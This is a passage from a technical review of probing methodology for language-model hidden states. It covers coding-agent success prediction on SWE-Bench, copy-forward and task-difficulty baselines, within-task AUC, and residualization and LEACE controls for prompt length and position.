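The other signal is the test output already in the conversation. For the label "breaks a passing test", this output may even give the answer, since most pass-to-pass tests are already in the project and the agent can run them. Benchmarks usually withhold the fail-to-pass tests until grading, but agents often write their own script to reproduce the bug, and its output tends to match the results of those tests.

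Neither of Silva and colleagues' checks would rule out this cue, because test output looks much the same across Python projects, and words such as "failed" and "error" are common in other languages too.

One control is a baseline that predicts the label from the latest printed result alone. Another is to score the probe only on hidden states recorded after an edit and before the agent next runs any code, when the printed result still describes an older version of the program. In steps 9 to 14 of the example, that result would show two failures that the edit has just fixed and include nothing about the empty list. A probe that gives the edited program's labels at those steps can't be repeating the output. It might still be reading the agent's explanation of the change, or the agent's confidence in the change.

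Swapping "failed" for "passed" in the conversation and checking whether the probe's reading changes would give an ambiguous result, because a model that keeps track of the program should also change its estimate when the test results change.

### Predicting edits that the agent has not made

Silva and colleagues also asked whether hidden states predict the outcome of later edits. For each number of steps k from 0 to 50, they trained probes to predict the label that the program would have k steps later. They call the distance over which this works the agent's "latent programming horizon" and put it at roughly 25 steps. For the label "passes all tests" on Laguna, the best layer's AUC was approximately:

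| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

AUC falls steeply up to about 25 steps and then stays nearly level. Qwen's probes show the same pattern.

The scores at 0 steps are higher than the 0.727 and 0.732 in the main results because the test data differ. A prediction 50 steps ahead requires a run that continues for at least another 50 steps, and only 40% to 60% of the runs are long enough. Because runs are limited to 100 steps, every hidden state in this analysis must also come from the first half of the allowed steps. A larger share of these states may precede the first edit, which would make the progress cue stronger and could explain the higher scores. Silva and colleagues repeated the analysis for up to 15 steps, which keeps 90% to 99% of the runs, and AUC again rose as the distance shrank. The loss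 of short runs therefore does not create this pattern, but it may affect how high the scores are.

A horizon of 25 steps is very long compared with how far ahead probes can predict in ordinary text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on three models to predict the token that the model would write k places later. By eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only token frequency. In an agent's run of 36,000 tokens and at most 100 steps, 25 steps cover at least 9,000 tokens on average. The difference is less surprising because a program label may well stay the same over 25 steps, while the token eight places ahead is usually different from the current one.

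### The copy-forward baseline

Each label lasts until the next edit, so a probe that reads only the present label will also predict future ones. Silva and colleagues compared their probes for future labels with chance, an AUC of 0.50. A fairer comparison is the copy-forward baseline, which predicts that the label will not change.

Suppose an agent makes two edits at random places in a run of 52 steps. The chance that neither falls within a given window of 10 steps is

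(42 × 41) / (52 × 51) ≈ 0.65

so the label stays the same at least 65% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because many edits do not change the label.

This can be turned into an AUC. Suppose a probe reads the present label with an AUC of A and knows nothing about the future. If s is the chance of no edit within k steps, and an edit replaces the label with a random new one at the same overall pass rate, the probe's AUC for the label k steps ahead is

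AUC(k) = 0.5 + s(A − 0.5)

Starting from A = 0.77, the value for SWE-Bench-Verified, this gives:

| Steps ahead | No edit, if the run has 2 edits | AUC | No edit, if the run has 4 edits | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The measured AUC at 25 steps, about 0.55, lies between the values for the two imaginary agents. A probe with no foresight would therefore also show a steep fall over the first 25 steps. Real edits come in clusters and their results are not random, so the table does not prove that copying explains the whole curve. Silva and colleagues' data include the time of every edit and the label after it, so anyone with the data could compute the actual baseline.

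Lasting differences between tasks could explain the level part of the curve. Copying cannot, since few labels would stay the same for 50 steps in a run with several edits. If an agent usually solves one task and rarely another, a probe that identifies the easier task will predict later success at any distance, without any information about the edits to come. The plateau on SWE-Bench-Pro may be higher only because its tasks differ more in how often the agent succeeds. Flat curves are hard to interpret in general. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained small nonlinear probes to predict a model's own later hidden states, found similar errors at every distance, and called the results inconclusive about long-range planning.

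A stricter test would use only hidden states whose code currently fails and require the probe to rank those followed by a successful edit above those followed by a failed one. Copying the present label would score exactly 0.5, because it is the same for every state. The steps before the first edit suit this test well. Taking all the states from the same step would remove the progress cue, and comparing pairs from the same task would also remove differences in difficulty.

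Even a probe that passed this test might be reading a plan that the agent had already written down. In the repair of `mean`, the agent may write, several steps before the edit, that it should delete `- 1`. The same predictor therefore also needs to be trained on the text, for comparison. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made a similar comparison for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Probes on the network's internal state predicted its moves up to ten steps ahead slightly better than probes given only the board.

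Despite that small margin, the same study found evidence that the network does plan, in terms of what will happen at each square. According to the study, a probe for "the move in six steps" does badly because several planned paths may be open at once. A future test result could be a similarly poor label for what a coding agent plans. For example, the agent might decide early which function to change but leave open how to change it.

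### Future states in Karel

Jin and Rinard trained probes on their Karel model, a small transformer that writes programs to move a robot around a grid. The probes predicted the robot's state after one or two further instructions, which the model had not yet written. For comparison, they reported a copying baseline, which takes the robot's true current state and predicts that it will not change.

| Predictor | Current state (%) | One instruction ahead (%) | Two instructions ahead (%) |
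|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Copying the current state | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Copying beats every probe at predicting one instruction ahead. Two instructions ahead, only the probe with two hidden layers beats copying, by 77.3% to 75.6%. The probe with one hidden layer scores 72.5%. If the probes had been compared with guessing instead, all of their results would have looked like evidence of foresight.

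The baseline is demanding because it starts from the true state, while the probes have to infer the state from the model's activations and often get it wrong. A probe that could only read the current state and copy it forward would probably score well below 75.6% two instructions ahead. Jin and Rinard also point out that copying gets worse much faster than the probes do, and they conclude that the model encodes something about what it intends to write. A lead of 1.7 points for one probe out of three is weak support, but the slow decline in accuracy of all three is harder to explain by copying alone.

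Some of this ability to predict later states is unsurprising. Jin and Rinard recorded each hidden state just before the model wrote an instruction, and their "current" state already includes that instruction's effect. A language model computes its next token from its hidden state, so the hidden state must contain information about the next instruction. The probes were less accurate, especially for current and future states, when Jin and Rinard made the model follow the randomly generated reference programs instead of its own output. This is consistent with the hidden states reflecting the model's own next instructions, although a random program is also harder for any predictor to anticipate.

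Jin and Rinard's test with changed instructions also covers future states. Under the adversarial rules, which give every instruction a new effect, the accuracy of the probe with two hidden layers fell by 11.6 points for the state two instructions ahead and by 6.2 points for the current state. The larger drop could mean that reading future states depends more on the model's own knowledge of the rules, since the probe has no written instructions to work from. But accuracy would also fall because the robot turns or tries to move at every instruction under these rules, which makes its future state harder to predict from its present one.

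The flip rules, which swap left and right turns, avoid this problem because the robot stays put as often as under the original rules. The same probe scored 75.6% two instructions ahead under the flip rules. Copying should score about the same under both sets of rules, so the probe's small lead over copying disappears when the labels follow rules the model never learned. This is modest evidence that the lead comes from the model and not from the probe.

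## Task difficulty as a source of false signal

Coding agents solve some tasks almost every time and fail others almost every time. If a probe can detect which kind of task an agent is working on, it can predict success well without any information about the code.

In an October 2026 analysis, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two repair tasks from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving task 10914 nine times and task 10973 once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1, and ignores everything the agent did. The 10 successes and 10 failures form 100 pairs:

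| Successful attempt at | Failed attempt at | Pairs | Credit for correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10914 | 10973 | 81 | 81 |
| 10973 | 10914 | 1 | 0 |
| 10914 | 10914 | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| 10973 | 10973 | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |

The pooled AUC is 90/100, or 0.90. The within-task AUC is 9/18, or 0.50, because the predictor gives all attempts at the same task the same score.

### How few pairs come from the same task

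In the formula for pooled AUC given earlier, within-task AUC has a weight of w, the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. If the agent has Pᵤ successful and Fᵤ failed attempts at task u, then

w = Σ PᵤFᵤ / (Σ Pᵤ × Σ Fᵤ)

For the two Django tasks, w is 18/100 and the cross-task AUC is 81/82, so the pooled AUC is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

The weight w shrinks as the number of tasks in a benchmark grows. If an agent had the same success rate on each of T tasks, with equally many attempts at each, w would be 1/T. Real values are lower because many tasks have only successes or only failures and contribute no same-task pairs. For Laguna's runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, w is 0.00068, so over 99.93% of the pairs compare different tasks.

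A probe that reads the code would rank many cross-task pairs correctly and so have a high pooled AUC, but a probe for task difficulty can get the same score.

To find out how high difficulty alone can go, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same model failed in its other runs at the same task. They compared it with predictors trained on the agent's messages and actions, using 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models:

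| Predictor | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor with the highest pooled AUC is an oracle that uses no information from the run itself. On another 67,074 runs, all by one model, it reached 0.974.

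The oracle's within-task AUC is misleading when the oracle scores each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same task. On Django task 10914, each successful attempt gets 8/9 and the failed attempt gets 9/9, so the failure ranks above every success and the AUC is 0. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* points out that this always happens and that the result carries no information about the attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead use the plain task average, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

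Hidden states contain enough information for a probe to act somewhat like this oracle. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models and found a correlation of about 0.88 between the probes' predictions and human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics.

### Hidden-state probes on the coding agents' runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested hidden states directly, using the SWE-Bench-Verified runs by Laguna and Qwen that Silva and colleagues had released with their July 2026 study. Their probes predicted whether a run would eventually succeed, rather than properties of the code at the current step as in the July study.

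The released files include the exact tokens each model processed, so the researchers could replay them and record the hidden states. They stopped each run after the agent's first, third, fifth or tenth turn and took the hidden state of the last token it had written, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. For each combination of turn and layer, they trained a logistic regression on all 2,048 coordinates. They put all attempts at a task in the same fold and used a second grouped split inside each training fold to choose the strength of the L2 penalty.

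To save memory, the researchers excluded runs longer than 16,000 tokens, which reduced the number of Laguna's tasks with both a successful and a failed run from 203 to 142.

| Model | Tasks with both outcomes | Mean within-task AUC | Combinations significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna | 142 | 0.513 | none |
| Qwen | 174 | 0.509 | one, at 0.551 |

The researchers also trained a baseline on only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns so far. On Laguna's runs, the baseline's pooled AUC was higher than the best hidden-state probe's by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. But its within-task AUC was only 0.502 to 0.503. The length of a run so far apparently helped to identify hard tasks, but not to distinguish bad attempts from good ones at the same task.

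Several checks make a programming error unlikely. As a positive control, the researchers gave the probe a feature that encoded the outcome, and it scored 1.000. With random noise or shuffled labels, the negative controls, it scored near 0.5. A separate implementation of within-task AUC matched the original to nine decimal places. But a feature that encodes the outcome is very easy to find, so the positive control does not show that the probes could detect a faint signal among 2,048 coordinates. A harder test would have been to plant a weak signal and check whether the probes found it.

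The sample size also limits the conclusion. For Laguna, the standard error was 0.0193, so the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true within-task AUC of about 0.554. Strong early signals are therefore unlikely, but a value such as 0.53 remains possible. Training the probes on runs from all tasks together also rewarded them for learning task difficulty. A probe trained to separate attempts at the same task might find more signal.

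Srinivasan and colleagues tried that kind of training on the text and actions of runs, not on hidden states. They used 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and agent software. In the largest set, a predictor trained only on differences between attempts at the same task had a within-task AUC of 0.50 after 20,000 tokens, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.51. A small language model fine-tuned on matched successes and failures also scored 0.50. For both predictors, a formal equivalence test put the AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, which is a stronger result than finding no significant effect.

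This confirmation is only partly independent, because the two studies share an author and the largest set is the same collection of 67,074 runs on which the difficulty oracle scored 0.974.

### Later in the run, and with weaker agents

Attempts at the same task become easier to tell apart as they go on. Runs that end early drop out of later measurements, which could create a false trend, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed a fixed set of 63,657 Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On Silva and colleagues' runs, predictors based on the agent's behavior were near chance in the early turns and reached 0.656 when given the full run.

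In Srinivasan and colleagues' largest set, the rise came later and was smaller, reaching 0.52 after 30,000 tokens, 0.54 after 40,000 and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. Even at the end, the share of the correct patch that the agent's edits overlapped gave a within-task AUC of only 0.62.

The signal also appears to be stronger for weaker agents. After ten turns, the within-task AUC was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Across 17 models on a benchmark of assistant tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between a model's capability and its within-task AUC. The weakest model had an AUC of 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. These per-model figures are rough because the benchmark has only 1,000 same-task pairs across all 17 models. The models also differ in ways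 other than capability, so the cause is uncertain. One possible explanation is that weak agents make obvious mistakes, such as repeating a command that has failed, while strong agents tend to make subtler errors in otherwise sensible runs.

In simulations based on Laguna's recorded runs, stopping bad runs early helped the agent solve more tasks on a fixed token budget only when the monitor had a within-task AUC of at least about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. Knowing which tasks were easy helped much more. With a budget of 2 million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use let Qwen solve 162 tasks, compared with 53 when it took them in turn.

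Differences in task difficulty can make a monitor seem to work. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated restarting the runs that their predictor scored lowest. In one setting, the share of tasks solved was 1.98 percentage points higher than when the same number of runs were restarted at random. Nearly all of the gain came from not restarting runs on easy tasks, and letting every run continue would have solved more tasks than either policy.

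### When each model tries each task once

Many public collections of runs have only one attempt per model at each task. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied 3,492 such runs by seven models on SWE-Bench-Verified. They measured a task's difficulty by the share of 16 other models that failed it. Among runs still going after 20 steps, this score alone predicted the outcome with a pooled AUC of 0.92, while predictors that used the run's text reached 0.62 to 0.63. Again, nearly all of the pairs (99.66%) were of runs on different tasks.

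The remaining pairs have another confound because they involve different models on the same task. The weaker model is more likely to fail, so a predictor can beat chance just by recognizing the model. A predictor given only the model's name reached an AUC of 0.72 on these pairs, compared with 0.60 to 0.61 for the text predictors.

Shi and Assunção checked whether the predictors were recognizing the model by looking only at pairs in which the generally stronger model had failed and the weaker one had succeeded. A predictor that follows the run should still score above 0.5 on these pairs, but the text predictors scored about 0.42, which suggests that they had partly learned which model was which. Adding their scores to difficulty and model identity had at most a negligible effect on the pooled AUC in all 18 versions tested.

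*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) shows how much differences between models can raise a pooled score. Its method predicts success from an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. With every task assigned the same difficulty, the AUC was still 0.715, only because some agents are better than others. Within-task AUC therefore has to keep the model fixed as well as the task. Silva and colleagues trained separate probes for Laguna and Qwen, so their scores do not have this problem.

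### The same confound in mathematical reasoning

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut tested a published claim that hidden states reveal whether a chain of reasoning will succeed after four tokens of it. The original study had one attempt per problem, so it could not separate signs that an attempt would succeed from signs that the problem was easy. Bulut rebuilt the probe using a public collection of 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model at each of 128 mathematics problems.

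The rebuilt probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within problems, it scored 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed near chance at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens. The 22 problems with enough successes and failures for the within-problem test included 94% of all failures. The pooled score fell to 0.586 by the sixteenth token. Bulut attributes this drop to information about the problem that the first few hidden states still carry from the prompt, which fades as the model writes.

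A probe trained on many problems might overlook differences between attempts at the same problem, so Bulut also subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes anything all attempts at that problem share. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Separate probes for each problem showed a strong signal from the start in three of the 22, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these three, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had skipped the reasoning. The hidden states therefore contain some information about the attempt, but the original score came mostly from other information.

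*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a stronger positive result, from a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe used hidden states averaged over the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions, and only included answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, it ranked the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. Difficulty cannot explain this result, because both answers in each pair are to the same question. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the information was largely visible in the text. The same test on grade-school mathematics was inconclusive.

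### Repeated attempts and question-only baselines

The most direct remedy is to have the same model attempt each task several times, then score the probe within tasks. How many attempts this takes depends on how often the outcome varies. If a model solves a task with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

If a model solves a task with probability 0.9, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 18% in two independent attempts and 65% in ten. Tasks that the model always solves or always fails never contribute to a within-task AUC, so the AUC describes only tasks of intermediate difficulty for that model.

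The usual formula also gives every pair equal weight. With ten attempts per task, a task with five successes contributes 25 pairs, while one with nine successes contributes nine. A probe that works only on the few tasks with rare failures, as in three of Bulut's problems, will barely raise the average. It is therefore worth also reporting an average that weights tasks equally and looking at how scores vary between tasks.

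Within-task scoring is impossible when each task has only one attempt. Researchers can instead use a question-only baseline, which predicts the outcome from what is known before the model starts, and check whether adding hidden states from the run improves the prediction.

This comparison depends on how well the baseline estimates difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a baseline on the issue text and repository name, and its pooled AUC on the Llama runs was only 0.598, far below the oracle's 0.945. A probe could easily beat 0.598 just by estimating difficulty better. On programming problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues got up to 0.86 from the words of the problem and up to 0.91 from a linear probe on the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt. A better baseline for hidden-state studies is therefore the same kind of probe trained on the hidden states at the end of the prompt,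 before the model has written anything. Researchers can then measure how much the later hidden states add.

Past outcomes are an even stronger baseline when they are available. On the assistant benchmark, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted each run's result from the same model's other attempts at the task, with a pooled AUC of 0.894. Features of the run alone gave 0.726. Using both gave 0.923, which is 0.029 higher than using the other attempts alone.

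A small test set can leave it unclear whether hidden states improve on predictions made from the question alone. Bulut compared a question-only baseline with a predictor that also used signals from the first 512 tokens, including summaries of the hidden states. The AUC was 0.83 for the baseline and 0.85 with the added signals. The test set had only 33 runs, and the interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167, which includes both no effect and a large one.

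### What this means for probes of the current code

Silva and colleagues' best probes had a pooled AUC of 0.83 for whether the current code passes its tests. The later analysis tested a different label, the final outcome, at an early stage of the run, so it does not refute their claim that hidden states encode whether the current code passes. The median run lasts 52 steps, and the later probes stopped at turn ten or earlier. Before the first edit, every attempt at a task has the same code, so even a probe that read the current code perfectly would have a within-task AUC of 0.5 for the final outcome.

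The analysis does weaken the case that a high pooled AUC means the model represents the program, because hidden states from the same models on the same tasks can support a pooled score that mostly disappears when it is computed within each task. Difficulty also affects the labels for current code, since an agent's code passes more of the time on easy tasks. Suppose half of the recorded hidden states come from easy tasks, where the code passes 50% of the time, and half from hard tasks, where it passes 5% of the time. A probe that could only tell easy tasks from hard ones would have a pooled AUC of 0.78, higher than Laguna's main scores for this property, 0.727 and 0.732.

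The results bear more directly on the claim that hidden states predict the outcomes of future edits. A typical Laguna run on SWE-Bench-Verified lasts 55 steps, so after ten turns its final result is about 45 steps away. At that distance, Silva and colleagues' probes still scored slightly above chance when tasks were pooled. The near-chance scores within tasks are consistent with lasting differences in difficulty between tasks keeping the pooled curve above 0.5.

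Silva and colleagues reported no within-task AUC, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not use the labels for current code. An experiment that combined the two could settle whether difficulty explains the July result:

1. Take hidden states recorded after an edit and before the agent next runs any code.
2. Pair a state where the code passes with one where it fails, from two attempts by the same model at the same task, after the same number of edits.
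3. Train a probe on pairs from some tasks and test it on pairs from others, with error bars from resampling whole tasks.
4. Test two baselines on the same pairs, one that uses only the step number and length so far, and one that reads the agent's recent text.

The public runs already include the tokens, edits and test results. Most pairs would come from the first or second edit, because the median run on SWE-Bench-Verified has one edit for Qwen and two for Laguna. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the probe would score about 0.5. A score near the pooled 0.73 for Laguna or 0.83 for Qwen would rule that out, and would be easy to distinguish from 0.5 if the standard error were close to 0.02.

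## Prompt length, position and wording as sources of false signal

Researchers can measure prompt length and token position exactly, whereas they can only estimate task difficulty. They can therefore subtract the effects of length and position from the hidden states and check what a probe can still decode. Wording is harder to control for because no single number describes it.

### Subtracting the effect of prompt length

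Residualization subtracts from each coordinate of the hidden state the part that a nuisance variable predicts. For prompt length n, it has three steps:

1. Using only the training prompts, fit a straight line by least squares that predicts coordinate d from length: h_d ≈ α_d + β_d n.
2. In the training and test prompts alike, replace the coordinate with its residual, r_d = h_d − (α_d + β_d n).
3. Do the same for every coordinate, then train the probe on the residuals.

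If the researcher also used the test prompts in step 1, the line would fit them better than it fits new prompts, and the control would seem more effective than it is.

Here is one coordinate for four training prompts, with lengths in hundreds of tokens. The outcome is whether the program the model then writes passes its tests.

| Length | Outcome | Coordinate | Predicted from length | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
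| 1 | pass | 15 | 14 | +1 |
| 2 | pass | 17 | 18 | −1 |
| 3 | fail | 21 | 22 | −1 |
| 4 | fail | 27 | 26 | +1 |

The fitted line is 10 + 4n, where n is the prompt length in hundreds of tokens. Before the line is subtracted, low values of the coordinate always go with passing programs, so the coordinate predicts the outcome with an AUC of 1. The residuals have an AUC of 0.5. With the same line, a 600-token test prompt with a coordinate of 35 would have a residual of 35 − 34 = +1.

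The residuals still depend on prompt length, because least squares removes only the linear relationship. They are +1 for the shortest and longest prompts and −1 for the two in between, so a probe can still tell extreme lengths from medium ones. If medium-length prompts led to the most passing programs, even a linear probe could score well by using this difference.

Residualization can also remove real signal. Suppose another coordinate encodes only the outcome, with values of +1, +1, −1 and −1 for the same four prompts. The failures have longer prompts, so the fitted line slopes downward and the residuals are −0.2, +0.6, −0.6 and +0.2. The AUC falls from 1 to 0.75. If the signal and the nuisance variable have correlation r, residualization leaves 1 − r² of the signal's variance, which is one fifth here.

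When a confound correlates perfectly with the label, removing its effects leaves the probe no signal. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a linear probe on Qwen3-14B with questions from three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is inference to the best explanation). The probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After the researchers subtracted the effects of the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%). They concluded that the probe had detected only the format of the questions.

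But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so subtracting the effect of the benchmark also subtracted the effect of the label. Accuracy would have dropped to chance whatever the model represented. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove signal and suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and response length. The original 100% accuracy wasn't evidence that the model represents reasoning types either, since a probe for the source benchmark also scored 100%.

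### Linear concept erasure

A related method, which *LEACE* (2023) introduced, removes a concept from hidden states so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the states as little as possible. The name stands for "least-squares concept erasure". For a single nuisance variable, its formula is easy to compare with residualization. Let c be the vector of covariances between each coordinate and prompt length, and n̄ the average length. Residualization computes

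h′ = h − c (n − n̄) / Var(n)

and LEACE computes

h′ = h − c (n̂ − n̄) / Var(n̂)

where n̂ is the best linear estimate of the length from the hidden state itself. Both shift the hidden state along c, and both leave every coordinate uncorrelated with length in the data used for fitting. LEACE needs the true lengths only for fitting, which makes it suitable for a nuisance variable that is unknown for new examples, such as a human rating of difficulty. A prompt's length is always known, so here residualization is the simpler choice.

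However, EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post from a research group that works on open language models, describes a version of the method that uses the true value for every example, as residualization does, and warns that this can increase the information a nonlinear classifier can extract about the concept. For example, the coordinate that recorded only the outcome had two values before the subtraction, which did not reveal whether a passing program's prompt was 100 or 200 tokens long. Afterwards it had four values, one for each length. A nonlinear probe trained on residuals therefore needs a separate check for length.

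Ordinary LEACE can also leave information that a nonlinear classifier could recover, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of erasure in shared embeddings. The same study points out that AUC can stay above chance after erasure. Erasing a two-valued concept makes the average hidden state the same for both groups, but AUC depends on how individual scores rank. Suppose short prompts all get a probe score of 0, while four long prompts score 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups average 0, yet a random long prompt outranks a random short one 75% of the time.

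A variant called SPLINCE removes the concept while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the task label. This protects real signal but makes SPLINCE unsuitable for testing a confound. The difference between the mean hidden states of passing and failing programs is proportional to that covariance, so a mean-difference probe would keep the same direction, including any part that came from length.

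### Success predicted before any code is written

Di Cicco's probe uses activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the language model's first program will pass the tests. The language model passed on 40.1% of the 444 LiveCodeBench problems. To test whether prompt length explained the probe's success, Di Cicco used residualization, fitting new lines to the training problems for each of 50 random splits. He also trained four kinds of model on prompt length alone.

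| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with the effect of length subtracted | 0.842 |
| Length alone, logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Length alone, small neural network | 0.657 |
| Length alone, gradient boosting | 0.649 |
| Length alone, random forest | 0.642 |

A linear correction for length can leave traces of length behind if the relationship between length and success is curved. The nonlinear models could have used such a relationship, but none did better than logistic regression, so leftover traces of length are very unlikely to explain a score of 0.842.

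The drop of 0.039 does not measure how much the original probe relied on length. If longer problems tend to be harder, the subtraction also removed part of the signal for difficulty. The probe may also have compensated by giving more weight to other signals that predict the same outcome.

Difficulty could still explain the result after length is ruled out, and the design cannot separate difficulty from anything more specific. Randomness enters only when a language model samples the words of its answer, so ten attempts at the same problem start from the same hidden state at the end of the prompt. Any probe that reads this state gives all ten the same score, so its within-task AUC is exactly 0.5, however well it forecasts success. The 0.881 shows that the hidden state predicts which problems the model tends to solve.

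Merzouk and colleagues measured this kind of limit when they predicted the length of a model's answer from the end of the prompt. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question ten times. Each answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average, and this variation can't be predicted from the prompt alone. Their probe's error was 1.22 times as large. A similar experiment on code would show how close Di Cicco's probe comes to the best possible forecast.

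Di Cicco also studied repairs, where hidden states can differ between attempts because the new prompt contains the failed program and its error message. In an earlier version of the paper, he examined 246 first repairs, of which 108 succeeded. For each repair, he measured how the hidden state changed from the original prompt to the repair prompt, then took the difference between the average changes for successes and failures. This difference had a length of 14.22, compared with an average of 4.31 when he shuffled the labels.

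The failed programs also differed in length, averaging 178 tokens when the model repaired them successfully and 297 when it did not. After Di Cicco subtracted the effects of program length, prompt growth and error type, the difference between the two groups shrank to 7.13. This was still well above the 3.77 for shuffled labels, and Di Cicco concluded in the earlier version that a genuine signal of repair success remained.

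The current version withdraws that conclusion and reports a null result, because only 14 first repairs succeeded, too few to estimate a direction. In the earlier version, the model solved 14.0% of the problems at the first attempt and 29.1% of the rest at the second, or about 173 in total. In the current version, it solved 178 at the first attempt. Most of the earlier "repairs" were therefore probably problems that the model could already solve but had failed at first because of something such as output format. Residualization removed only the three nuisance variables that Di Cicco had measured, so it could not correct for an unmeasured one like this.

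### Position in the text

A probe applied to hidden states throughout a text can score well by detecting how far into the text each one occurs. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed a control for this. They had two models write out their reasoning on 25 tasks, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles. They copied each hidden state from the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled the copied state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. They used a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state.

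States early in the reasoning are more often recovering, so a probe could infer the position and predict that position's success rate. As with task difficulty, an ordinary shuffle of the labels would not reveal this. Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled labels only among states at the same position. If 30 of 100 states at the tenth token were labelled recovering before the shuffle, 30 still were after it, but they belonged to randomly chosen questions. A probe trained on these labels can succeed only by learning each position's success rate.

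A second control gave each position its own random label, shared by all the states at that position. The table shows the average AUC over the 25 tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| True labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity (true minus shuffled within position) | 0.284 | 0.263 |

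Position alone predicted little. Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, although it was only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgment questions, where the true score was also close to chance. The random labels were easier to learn, probably because position determined them completely, whereas a position's success rate predicts little about any single state there.

The control does not remove differences in difficulty between questions. Each position has at most one state per question, so the shuffle moves labels from one question to another. A probe that detects easy questions would do well on the true labels and fail on the shuffled ones, so its selectivity would be high. The questions in these data do differ in this way, since 350 of the 9,120 had no recovering state for Llama. To remove the effects of both position and difficulty, a researcher would have to compare recovering and failed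 states from the same question at nearby positions.

For the probes that Silva and colleagues trained on coding agents, progress through the run may account for much of the score. Applying the within-position shuffle here, by shuffling labels among runs at the same step, would show how well a probe can score from progress alone. Late steps would need to be grouped, since few runs last that long.

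When position has a known effect on the label, a formula can serve as the baseline. Merzouk and colleagues also predicted how many tokens remained at every point in an answer. Their baseline took the estimate made at the end of the prompt and subtracted one for each token written. For Llama on grade-school mathematics, the average error was 70.2 tokens for the best constant guess, 44.0 for this countdown and 36.6 for a probe that read each new hidden state. Most of the probe's improvement over the constant guess therefore required only the initial estimate and the position. The probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

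### The wording of the prompt

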